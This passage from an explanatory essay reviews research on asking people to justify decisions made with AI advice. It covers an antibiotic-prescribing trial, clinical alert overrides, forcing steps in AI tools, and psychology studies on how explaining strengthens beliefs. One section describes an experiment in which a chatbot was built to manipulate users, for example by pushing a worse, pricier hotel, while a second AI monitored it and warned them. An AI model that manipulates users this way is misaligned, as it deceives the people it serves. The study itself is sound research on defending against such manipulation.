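| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The two estimates for the end of the trial differ slightly, presumably because the follow-up used its own statistical model.

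Prescribing fell in every group, but it fell 7.0 percentage points more with written justification than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The extra fall was 5.2 points with peer comparison and 5.0 with suggested alternatives, though the last could be due to chance. Written justification had the largest estimated effect, but the three estimates are too close for the trial to show that it works better than the others.

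It is hard to say how much writing the reasons contributed, because peer comparison required no reasons and worked about as well. Doctors who received the peer comparison emails knew that someone was watching their prescribing, which might have been enough. Debra Goff, a pharmacist at Ohio State University who wasn't involved, told CIDRAP that people "comply when you know you're being watched". But the emails also told doctors how they were doing, so being watched may not explain the whole effect. With the justification box, doctors had to think of a reason and also knew that colleagues could read it, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

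The trial also meets only some of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified. The doctors knew about the box before they made each decision, and it was for explaining their reasoning. But they also knew their audience's views, because everyone had received the same education about guidelines. According to Lerner and Tetlock, knowing an audience's views encourages people to conform to them. Conforming was acceptable in this trial because it meant not prescribing a drug that wouldn't help.

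A user of generative AI is in a different position, because the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The trial's main measure counted only visits where an antibiotic was inappropriate, so a doctor who stopped prescribing antibiotics altogether would have had a perfect score. This measure showed how far doctors moved towards the approved choice, but not whether the box made them better at telling which patients needed an antibiotic.

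Much of the box's effect faded after it was removed. Over the following year, the rate in the written justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. By the end of that year, only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group.

The researchers suggest that doctors may have quickly noticed that the prompts had gone, whereas the emails had never depended on anything appearing during a visit. They also suggest that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of doctors' "professional self-image". Both explanations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), Linder, one of the researchers, concludes that clinics might keep the interventions permanently, since they are effective and fairly cheap.

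### Reasons entered to get past an alert

Hospitals have also asked doctors for reasons on a much larger scale, with far worse results. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, high doses and harmful drug interactions, and many systems let doctors override a warning if they give a reason. The warnings usually come from fixed rules, but a doctor overriding one is in a similar position to someone who has to justify rejecting AI advice.

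Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 31 months of records from two hospitals in Riyadh. The software produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, they had to choose an entry from a menu, and the software then gave them the option to type an explanation.

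The most common choice, at 43.4%, was "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Another 37.7% were "No Overridden Reason Selected", a menu option for giving no reason. Together, these two account for 81% of the overrides. Doctors typed something in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest named a hospital protocol or a consultant's order, and one explained that a patient was struggling with refills due on different days.

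Other hospitals have similar problems. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors chose "other" as their reason 98 times but explained what they meant in only 18 of these cases. The most common reason, given for 44% of the overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, which is at least a promise that someone could check later. Even so, reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate, and some exposed patients to seizures or dangerous falls in blood pressure.

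The contrast with the antibiotic trial probably has several causes, one of which is how often doctors were asked for a reason. In Riyadh, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for a hospital inpatient. In the year after the antibiotic trial, the 248 clinicians had 7,489 visits of the relevant kind, or about 30 each, and prescribed an antibiotic in a minority of them. A doctor can think of a real reason a few times a month, but not a few times per prescription. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, warns that too many alerts make doctors less sensitive to all of them, including the important ones.

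The two systems also had different audiences. An antibiotic note went into the patient's record, where the next doctor might see it. The hospitals in Riyadh collected about 4,500 override entries a day, and probably no one read them. Doctors who typed "CCCC" presumably didn't expect anyone to read their entries.

The consequences of a bad answer also differed. In the antibiotic trial, an empty box left an embarrassing line in the record. In Riyadh, doctors could continue just as quickly after a meaningless entry as after a good one, and colleagues were unlikely to notice.

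Finally, the doctors in Riyadh were usually right to override. Two pharmacists judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides to be appropriate. That sample contained similar numbers of common and rare alerts, so it understates how often doctors were right. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type gives about 87%. Most of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and the software could produce several just because a doctor combined tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin. People who have to justify an obviously correct decision thousands of times are likely to stop taking the question seriously, and they may do so even when it matters. Of the 37 sampled overrides of alerts about new drug allergies, 21 were inappropriate.

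This comparison can't show which difference matters most, because no one randomly varied them. But a rule that requires a reason for every AI suggestion, stores the answers in a log and accepts any text would have the same weaknesses as the alert system.

### Asking for reasons only when people disagree

Alert systems ask for a reason only when the doctor rejects the advice. Courts sometimes use similar rules. Virginia, for example, requires judges to file a written explanation only when they sentence someone outside the range in the state's guidelines. Designers of AI tools might want to copy this, because it involves much less writing than explaining every decision. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and people mostly accept its advice, they would have to explain perhaps five decisions in 100.

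However, this makes agreeing cheaper than disagreeing. Suppose a wrong decision costs the claims handler ten minutes of later work, and writing a reason takes two minutes. If *p* is the handler's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, accepting its advice costs 10*p* minutes on average. Rejecting it costs 10(1 − *p*) minutes, plus two for the reason. Rejecting is worthwhile only if

10(1 − *p*) + 2 < 10*p*, which means *p* > 0.6.

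With no rule, the handler would reject the advice whenever *p*, the probability that the AI is wrong, exceeded 0.5. If only rejection requires a reason, a handler who thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong will accept its advice to save two minutes of writing. If both choices require a reason, the handler spends the two minutes either way, so the threshold returns to 0.5. If only acceptance requires one, the threshold falls to 0.4. In general, requiring a reason for only one choice moves the threshold by the time spent writing divided by twice the time lost to a mistake, so the effect is largest for small decisions.

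Accountability can strengthen this effect. A handler who wrongly rejects the advice has signed an explanation of that decision, whereas one who accepts bad advice can say that the system recommended it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating what a third party wants can lead to worse decisions. They suggest that managers may consider how the people they answer to will regard an algorithm's advice. If those people think highly of the algorithm, following its advice is the safe choice for the manager, whether or not the advice is right.

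The clinical evidence on one-sided rules is less contradictory than it looks. Doctors in Riyadh had to give a reason only when they overrode an alert, yet they overrode 95% of alerts. Override rates have been high for decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of alerts, and cites earlier studies with figures between 58% and 96%. But clicking "Physician Approved Override" takes a second or so, which is too little effort to discourage anyone.

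The antibiotic trial shows what can happen when the demand is more burdensome. That demand was also one-sided, since doctors had to justify prescribing an antibiotic but not withholding one, and they moved towards withholding. The researchers wanted this, because they knew in advance which choice was usually wrong for these illnesses. Requiring people to justify rejecting AI advice, but not accepting it, would presumably push them towards accepting it. That would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, a trade-off that might be worth making with an excellent tool and users who often reject good advice.

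Even if it doesn't change anyone's choices, a rule that requires reasons only for disagreeing with the AI asks for them at the wrong point to catch AI errors. Someone about to accept a flawed suggestion has nothing to write, so the rule doesn't make them stop. An auditor can later read why people disagreed with the AI, but can't tell whether those who agreed checked its advice carefully or accepted it without reading it.

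Tao and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions, but it had no group that gave reasons only for rejecting, so it doesn't show that requiring both is better. Such a group would be easy to add. If the effort of giving a reason discourages students from rejecting suggestions, that group would accept more flawed ones than students who always had to give a reason.

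Asking users to explain a random selection of decisions, whether or not they agreed with the AI, would take less time. If the claims handler had to explain one decision in ten, this would add an average of 12 seconds per decision whether the handler accepted or rejected the AI's answer, so the requirement would not favour either choice. A manager might then have time to read the explanations, whereas nobody could read 4,500 a day. To meet Lerner and Tetlock's condition about timing, the handler would need to know from the start that the manager would ask about some decisions, but not which ones.

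## Which question to ask, and when to ask it

Accountability can give people a reason to think, but the question affects what they think about, and its timing affects what they can still change. Asking users before they see the AI's answer lets them form their own view, but they can't yet check the answer for mistakes. They can do so if the question comes afterwards, though they may have already accepted a mistake by then. Some tools also show the AI's planned steps, so users can question its approach as well as its finished work.

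### Pausing before the answer appears

Much of the research on forcing steps in AI tools builds on *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, but some later papers describe steps that its experiment did not require. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that people had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, and Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* that people had to explain why they accepted or rejected it.

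The study's 199 online participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour, choosing both from menus of about ten options. One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

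The other three groups got the same suggestions with a forcing step. One group had to click a button to see them. Another had to choose first, and could then look at the suggestions and change their choice. The third had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

Taken together, the three groups with a forcing step followed wrong suggestions less often than the two that saw the suggestions immediately. They still sometimes followed wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Nobody had to give a reason, so the result can't show that explaining helps. But it makes it more plausible that some of the benefit Tao and colleagues found from written reasons came from extra time or from having to form a view first.

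*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing steps also made people rely less on correct suggestions. Part of the fall in overreliance may therefore have come from people using the AI less, rather than getting better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found these designs harder to use, liked them less and trusted them less. A company that chose the design users said they preferred would probably reject the most effective one.

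The forcing steps also helped people more, on average, if they had a greater need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites a similar pattern for AI tools that give explanations without recommending a decision. A plausible reason is that software that makes people wait for 30 seconds can't make them spend that time thinking about carbohydrates.

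Withholding the answer may also help people learn. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe three experiments by Gajos and colleagues, also on nutrition, in which people learned more when the AI explained the relevant facts but left them to reach the conclusion. They also describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school maths students. Students with an ordinary AI assistant did better while they had it, but worse than students who had never had one once it was taken away. Students whose assistant had instructions meant to protect learning did not show this decline. Neither finding depended on users having to explain anything.

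### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions that do ask people to examine the AI's reasoning. Each of the 214 participants reviewed AI help with five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app or tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

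Participants read the plan and the draft, then rated how ready they were to use. What happened next depended on the group:

- The control group clicked a button to proceed.
- The assumptions group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could select an answer from a list or type their own.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
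- The last group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback on the AI's work, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted people as overreliant when they didn't identify the error in their feedback on a flawed plan.

| Outcome | Significant difference | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
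| Missed a planted error | Less often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.19 | 0.008 |
| Judged correctly whether there was an error | More often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Changed their readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with no question | V = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Found the question mentally demanding | Less with assumptions than with both questions | r = 0.12 | 0.01 |
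| Found the question helpful | More with both questions than with assumptions alone | r = 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Found the question helpful | More with both questions than with what-if alone | r = 0.10 | 0.01 |

Cramér's V (V) is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. For two groups of similar size, a V of 0.19 means the shares of errors they missed differed by at most about 19 percentage points. All the effects in the table are small.

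In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people asked the assumptions question overrelied on AI significantly less than people asked the what-if question, but not significantly less than people asked both questions or neither. Asking the what-if question, alone or with the assumptions question, didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with asking nothing. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question most effectively reduced overreliance without adding to people's workload, but the main results don't establish that it is better than no question. Overall workload was similar in all four groups (p = 0.39). People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone. Ghosh and colleagues also say that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the two ratings weren't significantly different.

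The result is unclear partly because the control group also had to write feedback, with money at stake, which gave them a good reason to look for errors. An extra question might help more in an ordinary tool, where nothing else prompts people to check.

A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, which reverses the main result. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless call the two analyses consistent. My best guess is that these percentages are the model's predictions of wrong judgements, which the paper mislabelled as right ones. If the labels were swapped, all four groups would be in the same order as in the main analysis, and the tasks with planted errors would again be harder than the others. The assumptions question would then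 look better than no question, but the appendix gives conflicting p-values for that comparison (0.002 and 0.33). The appendix can't settle the matter unless the researchers explain the reversal.

The groups also ended up different sizes. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to them in rotation, which should have produced equal numbers, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the groups started out equal, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful. However, 59 people finished in the group that answered both questions, so the assumptions question probably didn't make people drop out.

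Even so, there is a plausible reason for the assumptions question to work better than the what-if question. Suppose an AI plans to summarise app reviews, and one step is to compare the opinions of younger and older customers. Someone who asks what this step assumes will realise that the reviews need to include customers' ages, and can check whether they do. Someone who asks what would happen if the step failed might answer that the summary would have no section on age, which is true but doesn't show whether the step is possible.

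Something similar happened in interviews with 12 other people who tried both questions. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. After the assumptions question, this person went back to a particular step, where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question overall, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question.

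The two questions also differed in format. GPT-4o wrote a set of possible assumptions for each step, whereas the what-if question used a fixed template. Reading a good list of assumptions might help people even if they don't have to choose one. Both questions were about the plan, but people answered them after seeing the finished draft. The experiment didn't test asking before the AI writes the draft. That would save work when the plan is bad, and people might judge the plan differently without a polished draft in front of them.

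### Working through code before or after seeing it

Kazemitabaar and colleagues looked at learning instead of catching errors. They designed seven techniques that make students work with AI-written code before they can use it.

| Technique | What the student sees first | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Faint text of the code | Type over it while reading explanations |
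| Solve-Code-Puzzle | The lines of code in the wrong order | Put them in the right order |
| Verify-and-Review | Code with three or four added errors | Find and fix the errors |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | An outline of the solution in ordinary language | Turn it into code |
| Explain-before-Usage | The finished code | Answer three to five short questions about parts of it |
| Lead-and-Reveal | No code | Work out each step before seeing the code for it |
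| Trace-and-Predict | The finished code and an example input | Predict the values that the program will produce along the way |

Explain-before-Usage is similar to the explanation gate that Sankaranarayanan tested, except that its questions are about specific lines and it shows the right answer after three attempts. Some students said it helped them think more deeply. One objected that it helped them understand only "little bits" of the code, and another objected that some of the questions were about obvious lines.

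Lead-and-Reveal starts from the problem. For example, a student might ask an AI for a program that checks whether every bracket in a piece of text has a matching one. The AI writes the program but keeps it hidden, and asks what the program should do when it reaches an opening bracket. If the student answers that it should save the bracket for later, the tool shows the line of code that does this, with an explanation. It then asks what to check at a closing bracket. If the student says only that there must be an opening bracket, the tool gives a hint, because a round bracket can't close a square one. A better answer is that the most recently saved bracket must be of the same type. Finally, the tool asks what should be true at the end of the text, and the student has to work out that no saved brackets should be left over.

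By then the student has worked out the main ideas of the program, which reading finished code might not require. But the questions follow the AI's solution, so a student who planned to keep deleting neighbouring pairs until none remained would have to abandon that method, even though it also works. One participant complained of "constantly guessing what the AI was doing".

In the first study, 82 students from a university programming course did four tasks with AI, each using one of the seven techniques or, as a baseline, just receiving the code with an explanation. They then did two similar tasks without AI. The baseline group averaged 31.5 on these two tasks, and the Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3, the highest of any group. But each group had only 10 or 11 students, and scores within groups varied greatly. The difference was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.058 against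 a threshold of 0.007, which was set that low because the researchers were comparing seven techniques with the baseline.

The second study compared improved versions of the two most promising techniques. Lead-and-Reveal originally used multiple-choice questions, but students now had to answer in their own words, which makes it forced explanation in the strict sense. In Trace-and-Predict, students were now also asked to explain the highlighted code. Each of the 42 students used both techniques and the baseline, on different topics.

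| | Code and explanation only | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the AI-assisted task | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
| Average score on tasks without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Correlation between felt and actual ability | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The differences in test scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.150), and Lead-and-Reveal no longer had the advantage it showed in the first study. Students had only one short warm-up and one main task with each technique, so the study might have missed a benefit that takes longer to develop. But neither study shows that any of the techniques improves learning, and the second gives no reason to think that answering questions before seeing code teaches more than answering them afterwards.

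Kazemitabaar and colleagues put more weight on the last row of the table. After each main task, students rated how confident they were that they could write, modify or extend similar code without AI. These ratings correlated significantly with later test scores only for Lead-and-Reveal. The researchers take this as evidence that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability.

The evidence for this is weak. Even 0.26 is a low correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether it was significantly higher than the other two. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.017 also fits 84 observations better than 42, which suggests that the analysis treated each student's two test tasks as if they came from different people. With 42 observations, the p-value would be about 0.10.

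A correlation also can't show whether students were overconfident. If they all overestimated their ability by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. Researchers could test whether Lead-and-Reveal corrects false confidence by asking students to predict their test scores and comparing the predictions with the results.

### When forcing steps don't help

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The experiment had 373 participants, more than *To Trust or to Think* or the experiment on AI plans. None of the three forcing steps it tested reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing steps can even make automation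 bias worse.

The results with AI-written text are mixed. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people use a reference document to correct a language model's answers to questions from customers or employees. Each person did eight of these tasks. Some answers contained hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up. The researchers tested three forcing steps, which they called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First.

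People gave better answers overall when they had to complete a forcing step, but the steps didn't significantly reduce the harm hallucinations did to answer quality. People who already had a correct answer often added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. For example, someone might correctly write that a company pays for home internet but not for furniture, then add the AI's sentence saying employees can claim for a chair.

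Deciding first is therefore a less reliable safeguard for writing than for choosing an ingredient. With the meals, people who disagreed with the AI had to choose between its suggestion and their own, but with text they can keep both and avoid deciding which is right. A tool could instead show them the two conflicting sentences and ask which one the document supports.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a compulsory written answer more directly. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation. It appeared on screen as a dog, and when it detected manipulation, it barked and asked a question about what the chatbot had just written. One group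 could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example.

| | Share of manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning with an optional reply | 53.7% |
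| Warning with a compulsory reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning with an optional reply did significantly better than no help (p = 0.004). The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance (p = 0.194), so the experiment doesn't show that making people reply is harmful. But it also doesn't support the researchers' prediction that compulsory replies would work best.

The compulsory reply was also a weak form of forced explanation, because the tool accepted any text. Its error rates imply that it interrupted people about 13 times during a conversation with 28 chatbot messages, and that about four of those interruptions came when the chatbot wasn't supposed to be manipulating them. In these respects, the tool resembles the hospital alerts in Riyadh more than the antibiotic trial. The figures don't show whether people became better at recognising bad recommendations or just more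 suspicious of the chatbot in general.

### What might explain the difference

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't prove why some forcing steps worked and others didn't. One likely factor is how easily people can check the AI's answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five experiments with 731 participants in which AI explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* similarly treats forcing steps as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes.

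In the experiment with meals, people could check the AI's advice against the photo, and they could check a plan for summarising reviews against the reviews themselves. But a psychiatrist who has to predict whether a patient will become violent can't look up the answer and may not learn it for months. Making the psychiatrist pause gives them time to think but no new facts. That would help explain the failure in the psychiatric experiment, although I know of no test of this.

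Being able to check an answer can't be the full explanation, because the people who edited AI-written answers had a document to check them against. Whether people are asked a question probably matters too. A question about what a particular step assumes makes checking easier by giving people something specific to check, while an instruction to wait or to read carefully leaves them to decide where to look.

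A specific question can also direct attention away from the error. Ghosh and colleagues tested two questions, both about steps already in the plan, so neither directly helped people notice a missing step. Asking "What would a good plan include that this one doesn't?" might work better, but answering it requires more knowledge of the task. Since people don't know in advance what kind of mistake the AI has made, asking the same question every time will probably leave some kinds of error undetected.

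Timing may matter because interruptions compete with the task. According to brain-imaging research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people ignore warnings much less when they come at a quieter moment than when they interrupt a task. But a reminder that comes too early may be forgotten by the time people need it. Medicine offers some support for this, as training people in advance has had mixed results there. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that medical students made better diagnostic decisions in written cases when they used a mnemonic checklist. The best moment may therefore be a natural break just before a decision, such as when the user has finished reading but hasn't yet accepted anything.

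### Questions that fit the case

Designers could vary the question by having an AI write one for each case. Socratic questions lead people to examine their own reasoning, and Fischer and colleagues (2025) have proposed a taxonomy of them for decisions made with the help of machines. A tool could combine a taxonomy like this with the details of the case. It could then ask a claims handler "The AI treats the leak as gradual, but the customer says the pipe burst overnight. Which does the plumber's report support?" instead of "Are you sure?"

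The handler would find it hard to answer this without opening the plumber's report. But the question works only because the tool has noticed the conflict between the two accounts. An AI that has missed a problem in its own answer is unlikely to ask about it, and may ask a sensible question about something else, which could make the user more confident in a bad answer. Having a different model write the questions might help, provided the two models don't make the same mistakes.

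The quality of the questions also depends on how the AI produces them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues got noticeably better questions when the model first broke the solution into goals and steps and explained the reason for each. They also gave students more context before each question, because some students had found earlier questions confusing.

A tool can also turn its own assertions into questions, an approach that Danry and colleagues (2023) studied. Suppose someone reads that a library's closure must have caused a rise in crime because crime rose afterwards. An AI could ask, "If crime rose after the library closed, does that mean the closure caused it?" instead of saying that the conclusion doesn't follow. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that presenting an AI's assessments as questions improved people's discernment more than giving them causal explanations or no feedback. These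 questions don't need a typed answer, so they could take users much less time than forced explanation.

### Matching the question to the person

If forcing steps mainly help people who already like to think hard, they give the least help to those who need it most. Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more structured questions to people who rarely revise their first judgement, and lighter prompts to people who already reflect a lot. This seems sensible, since answering a question about a particular step takes less initiative than making use of an unexplained pause.

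But it's hard to know who needs which question. In the experiment on AI plans, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less likely to change their rating of the AI's work after the forcing step, and this may be because they had thought about it properly the first time. A tool that treated unchanged ratings as a sign of carelessness would give extra questions to the wrong people. It would be better to test whether a person catches known errors, by occasionally planting some and revealing them before they do any harm.

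Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the effect of their questions on accuracy depended on traits such as need for cognition, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.27). This could mean specific questions help a wider range of people than pauses do. But with only about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of these traits.

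## How giving reasons can strengthen a mistaken belief

Some questions make an AI's mistake harder to notice, especially if they are worded as if the AI is right. Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with chest pain, a cough, a fast heartbeat and a swollen calf, two days after a long flight. An AI tool suggests pneumonia, but she has a blood clot in her lung, which can cause the same chest symptoms and may kill her if untreated. Before continuing, the doctor must answer the question "Why is this diagnosis right?"

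The doctor writes that the pain, the cough and the heartbeat all fit pneumonia. This reason is true and more specific than most of the reasons students gave in Tao and colleagues' experiment. But the same signs also fit a clot, and the doctor may now be surer of the wrong answer. Psychologists have found several ways this can happen, mostly in experiments that didn't involve AI.

### Explaining a claim makes it seem more likely

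*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which having to explain or imagine a possibility made people more confident that it was true. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early example by Ross and colleagues, in which participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a particular event, such as suicide, might have happened later in the patient's life. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it was more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained theories became more confident in them, and this effect was still present a week later.

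Koehler's account is that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. They then treat a good fit as support, without asking how well the evidence fits anything else. Probability theory shows why that is a mistake:

odds of pneumonia over a clot, given the signs = odds beforehand × (chance of the signs with pneumonia ÷ chance of the signs with a clot)

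Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 4 to 1 for pneumonia over a clot, and 30% of patients with either illness have this combination of pain, cough and fast heartbeat. (All these numbers are invented.) The signs are equally common in both illnesses, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. But someone who only asks why pneumonia is right considers only how common the signs are in pneumonia. The swollen calf is much more informative. If 5% of pneumonia patients have one, compared with 40% of patients with a clot, the odds fall to 4 × 5/40, or 1 to 2, and a clot becomes the more likely diagnosis.

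A belief that people have explained can also outlast the evidence for it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain the link in writing. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious. People still tended to believe what the cases had suggested. The researchers attribute this partly to the explanations people had formed. So a doctor who has explained a diagnosis might hold on to it after the laboratory withdraws a test result that supported it.

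### Reasons that are easy to put into words

People sometimes know more than they can easily say. The doctor might feel that this patient looks too ill for an ordinary chest infection, but not write this in the box because it sounds vague. The reasons the doctor does write down may then influence the decision too much.

In the best-known experiment on this, described in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste strawberry jams and rate how much they liked them. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the correlation between students' ratings and experts' rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons but only 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

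The experiment has some weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed up the flavours. Five students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. Expert opinion is also a questionable standard, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake.

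Wilson and Schooler also ran a study in which 243 students chose between psychology courses. Students who listed reasons again made choices further from expert opinion, but the effect was weaker than for students who rated every piece of information about each course. People who knew more about their own attitudes were less affected. Writing reasons might therefore do less harm to the judgement of a specialist who has seen hundreds of clots than to that of a newly qualified doctor.

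*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) used a task with clearer right answers. People read pairs of stories and rated how soundly they matched, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A true match has the same plot with different characters. For example, a country offers computers to an enemy, which then promises not to attack again. A false match has another bird and another hunter, but this hunter promises not to attack in return for feathers and then shoots the bird anyway.

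| What people did for three minutes before rating | True match, first experiment | False match, first experiment | True match, second experiment | False match, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a crossword | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Wrote out the first story from memory | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Wrote reasons for their rating | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Writing reasons raised the ratings of false matches more than those of true ones, so people were slightly worse at telling the two apart. The evidence for this is modest. The decline wasn't statistically significant in the first experiment, with 72 participants. In the second, with 128, the p-value was 0.03 on a test for an effect in one direction, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06.

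People in the first experiment listed an average of 45.7 similarities and 7.1 differences, although the instructions asked for reasons without favouring either. Of the plot similarities they mentioned, 42% were false, because the two stories had different plots.

By contrast, Tao and colleagues found that writing reasons greatly improved students' discrimination. The results may differ because people in the story experiments had to turn the page before writing, so they couldn't check their reasons against the stories. Extra time may also have helped Tao's students, who took longer when they had to give reasons, whereas Sieck and colleagues kept the time equal. The flaws in the AI's suggestions may also have been easier to describe than a difference in plot.

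### Defending a choice

Once people have chosen an answer, they tend to look for reasons that support it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier studies in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain, and were willing to bet money on those answers. In one of their own experiments, people chose between two answers and then wrote a reason for or against their choice. Their confidence became more realistic only when they wrote a reason against it.

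This is somewhat reassuring about questions like "Why is this right?" People may already have thought of the supporting reasons, in which case the question would waste their time but neither strengthen nor correct their mistaken belief.

Timing matters here, as it does with accountability. If the doctor clicks "accept" before the box appears, they have already endorsed the AI's suggestion of pneumonia, and might explain away the swollen calf as a result of sitting still on the plane.

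People can also defend their own view against the AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people were less likely to follow advice that contradicted a decision they had already made. This helps when the advice is wrong, but it also makes people reject good advice. Overall performance in the study didn't significantly improve.

People can even defend choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even when counting those they mentioned later.

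Independent raters found that people explained these false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of the reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those reasons can't have led to the original choice. Hall (2010) reports similar results with jam and tea, where people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

People probably pay more attention to a diagnosis than to which of two strangers is prettier, but a similar mistake could still happen because AI tools often rewrite what users type. A doctor might write "possible clot, scan today", and the AI might change this to "probable pneumonia, review tomorrow". If the doctor signs it without noticing and a supervisor later asks for the reasoning, the doctor could defend pneumonia convincingly. The supervisor therefore can't tell from a fluent answer whether the reasons given led to the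 decision.

### Considering the opposite

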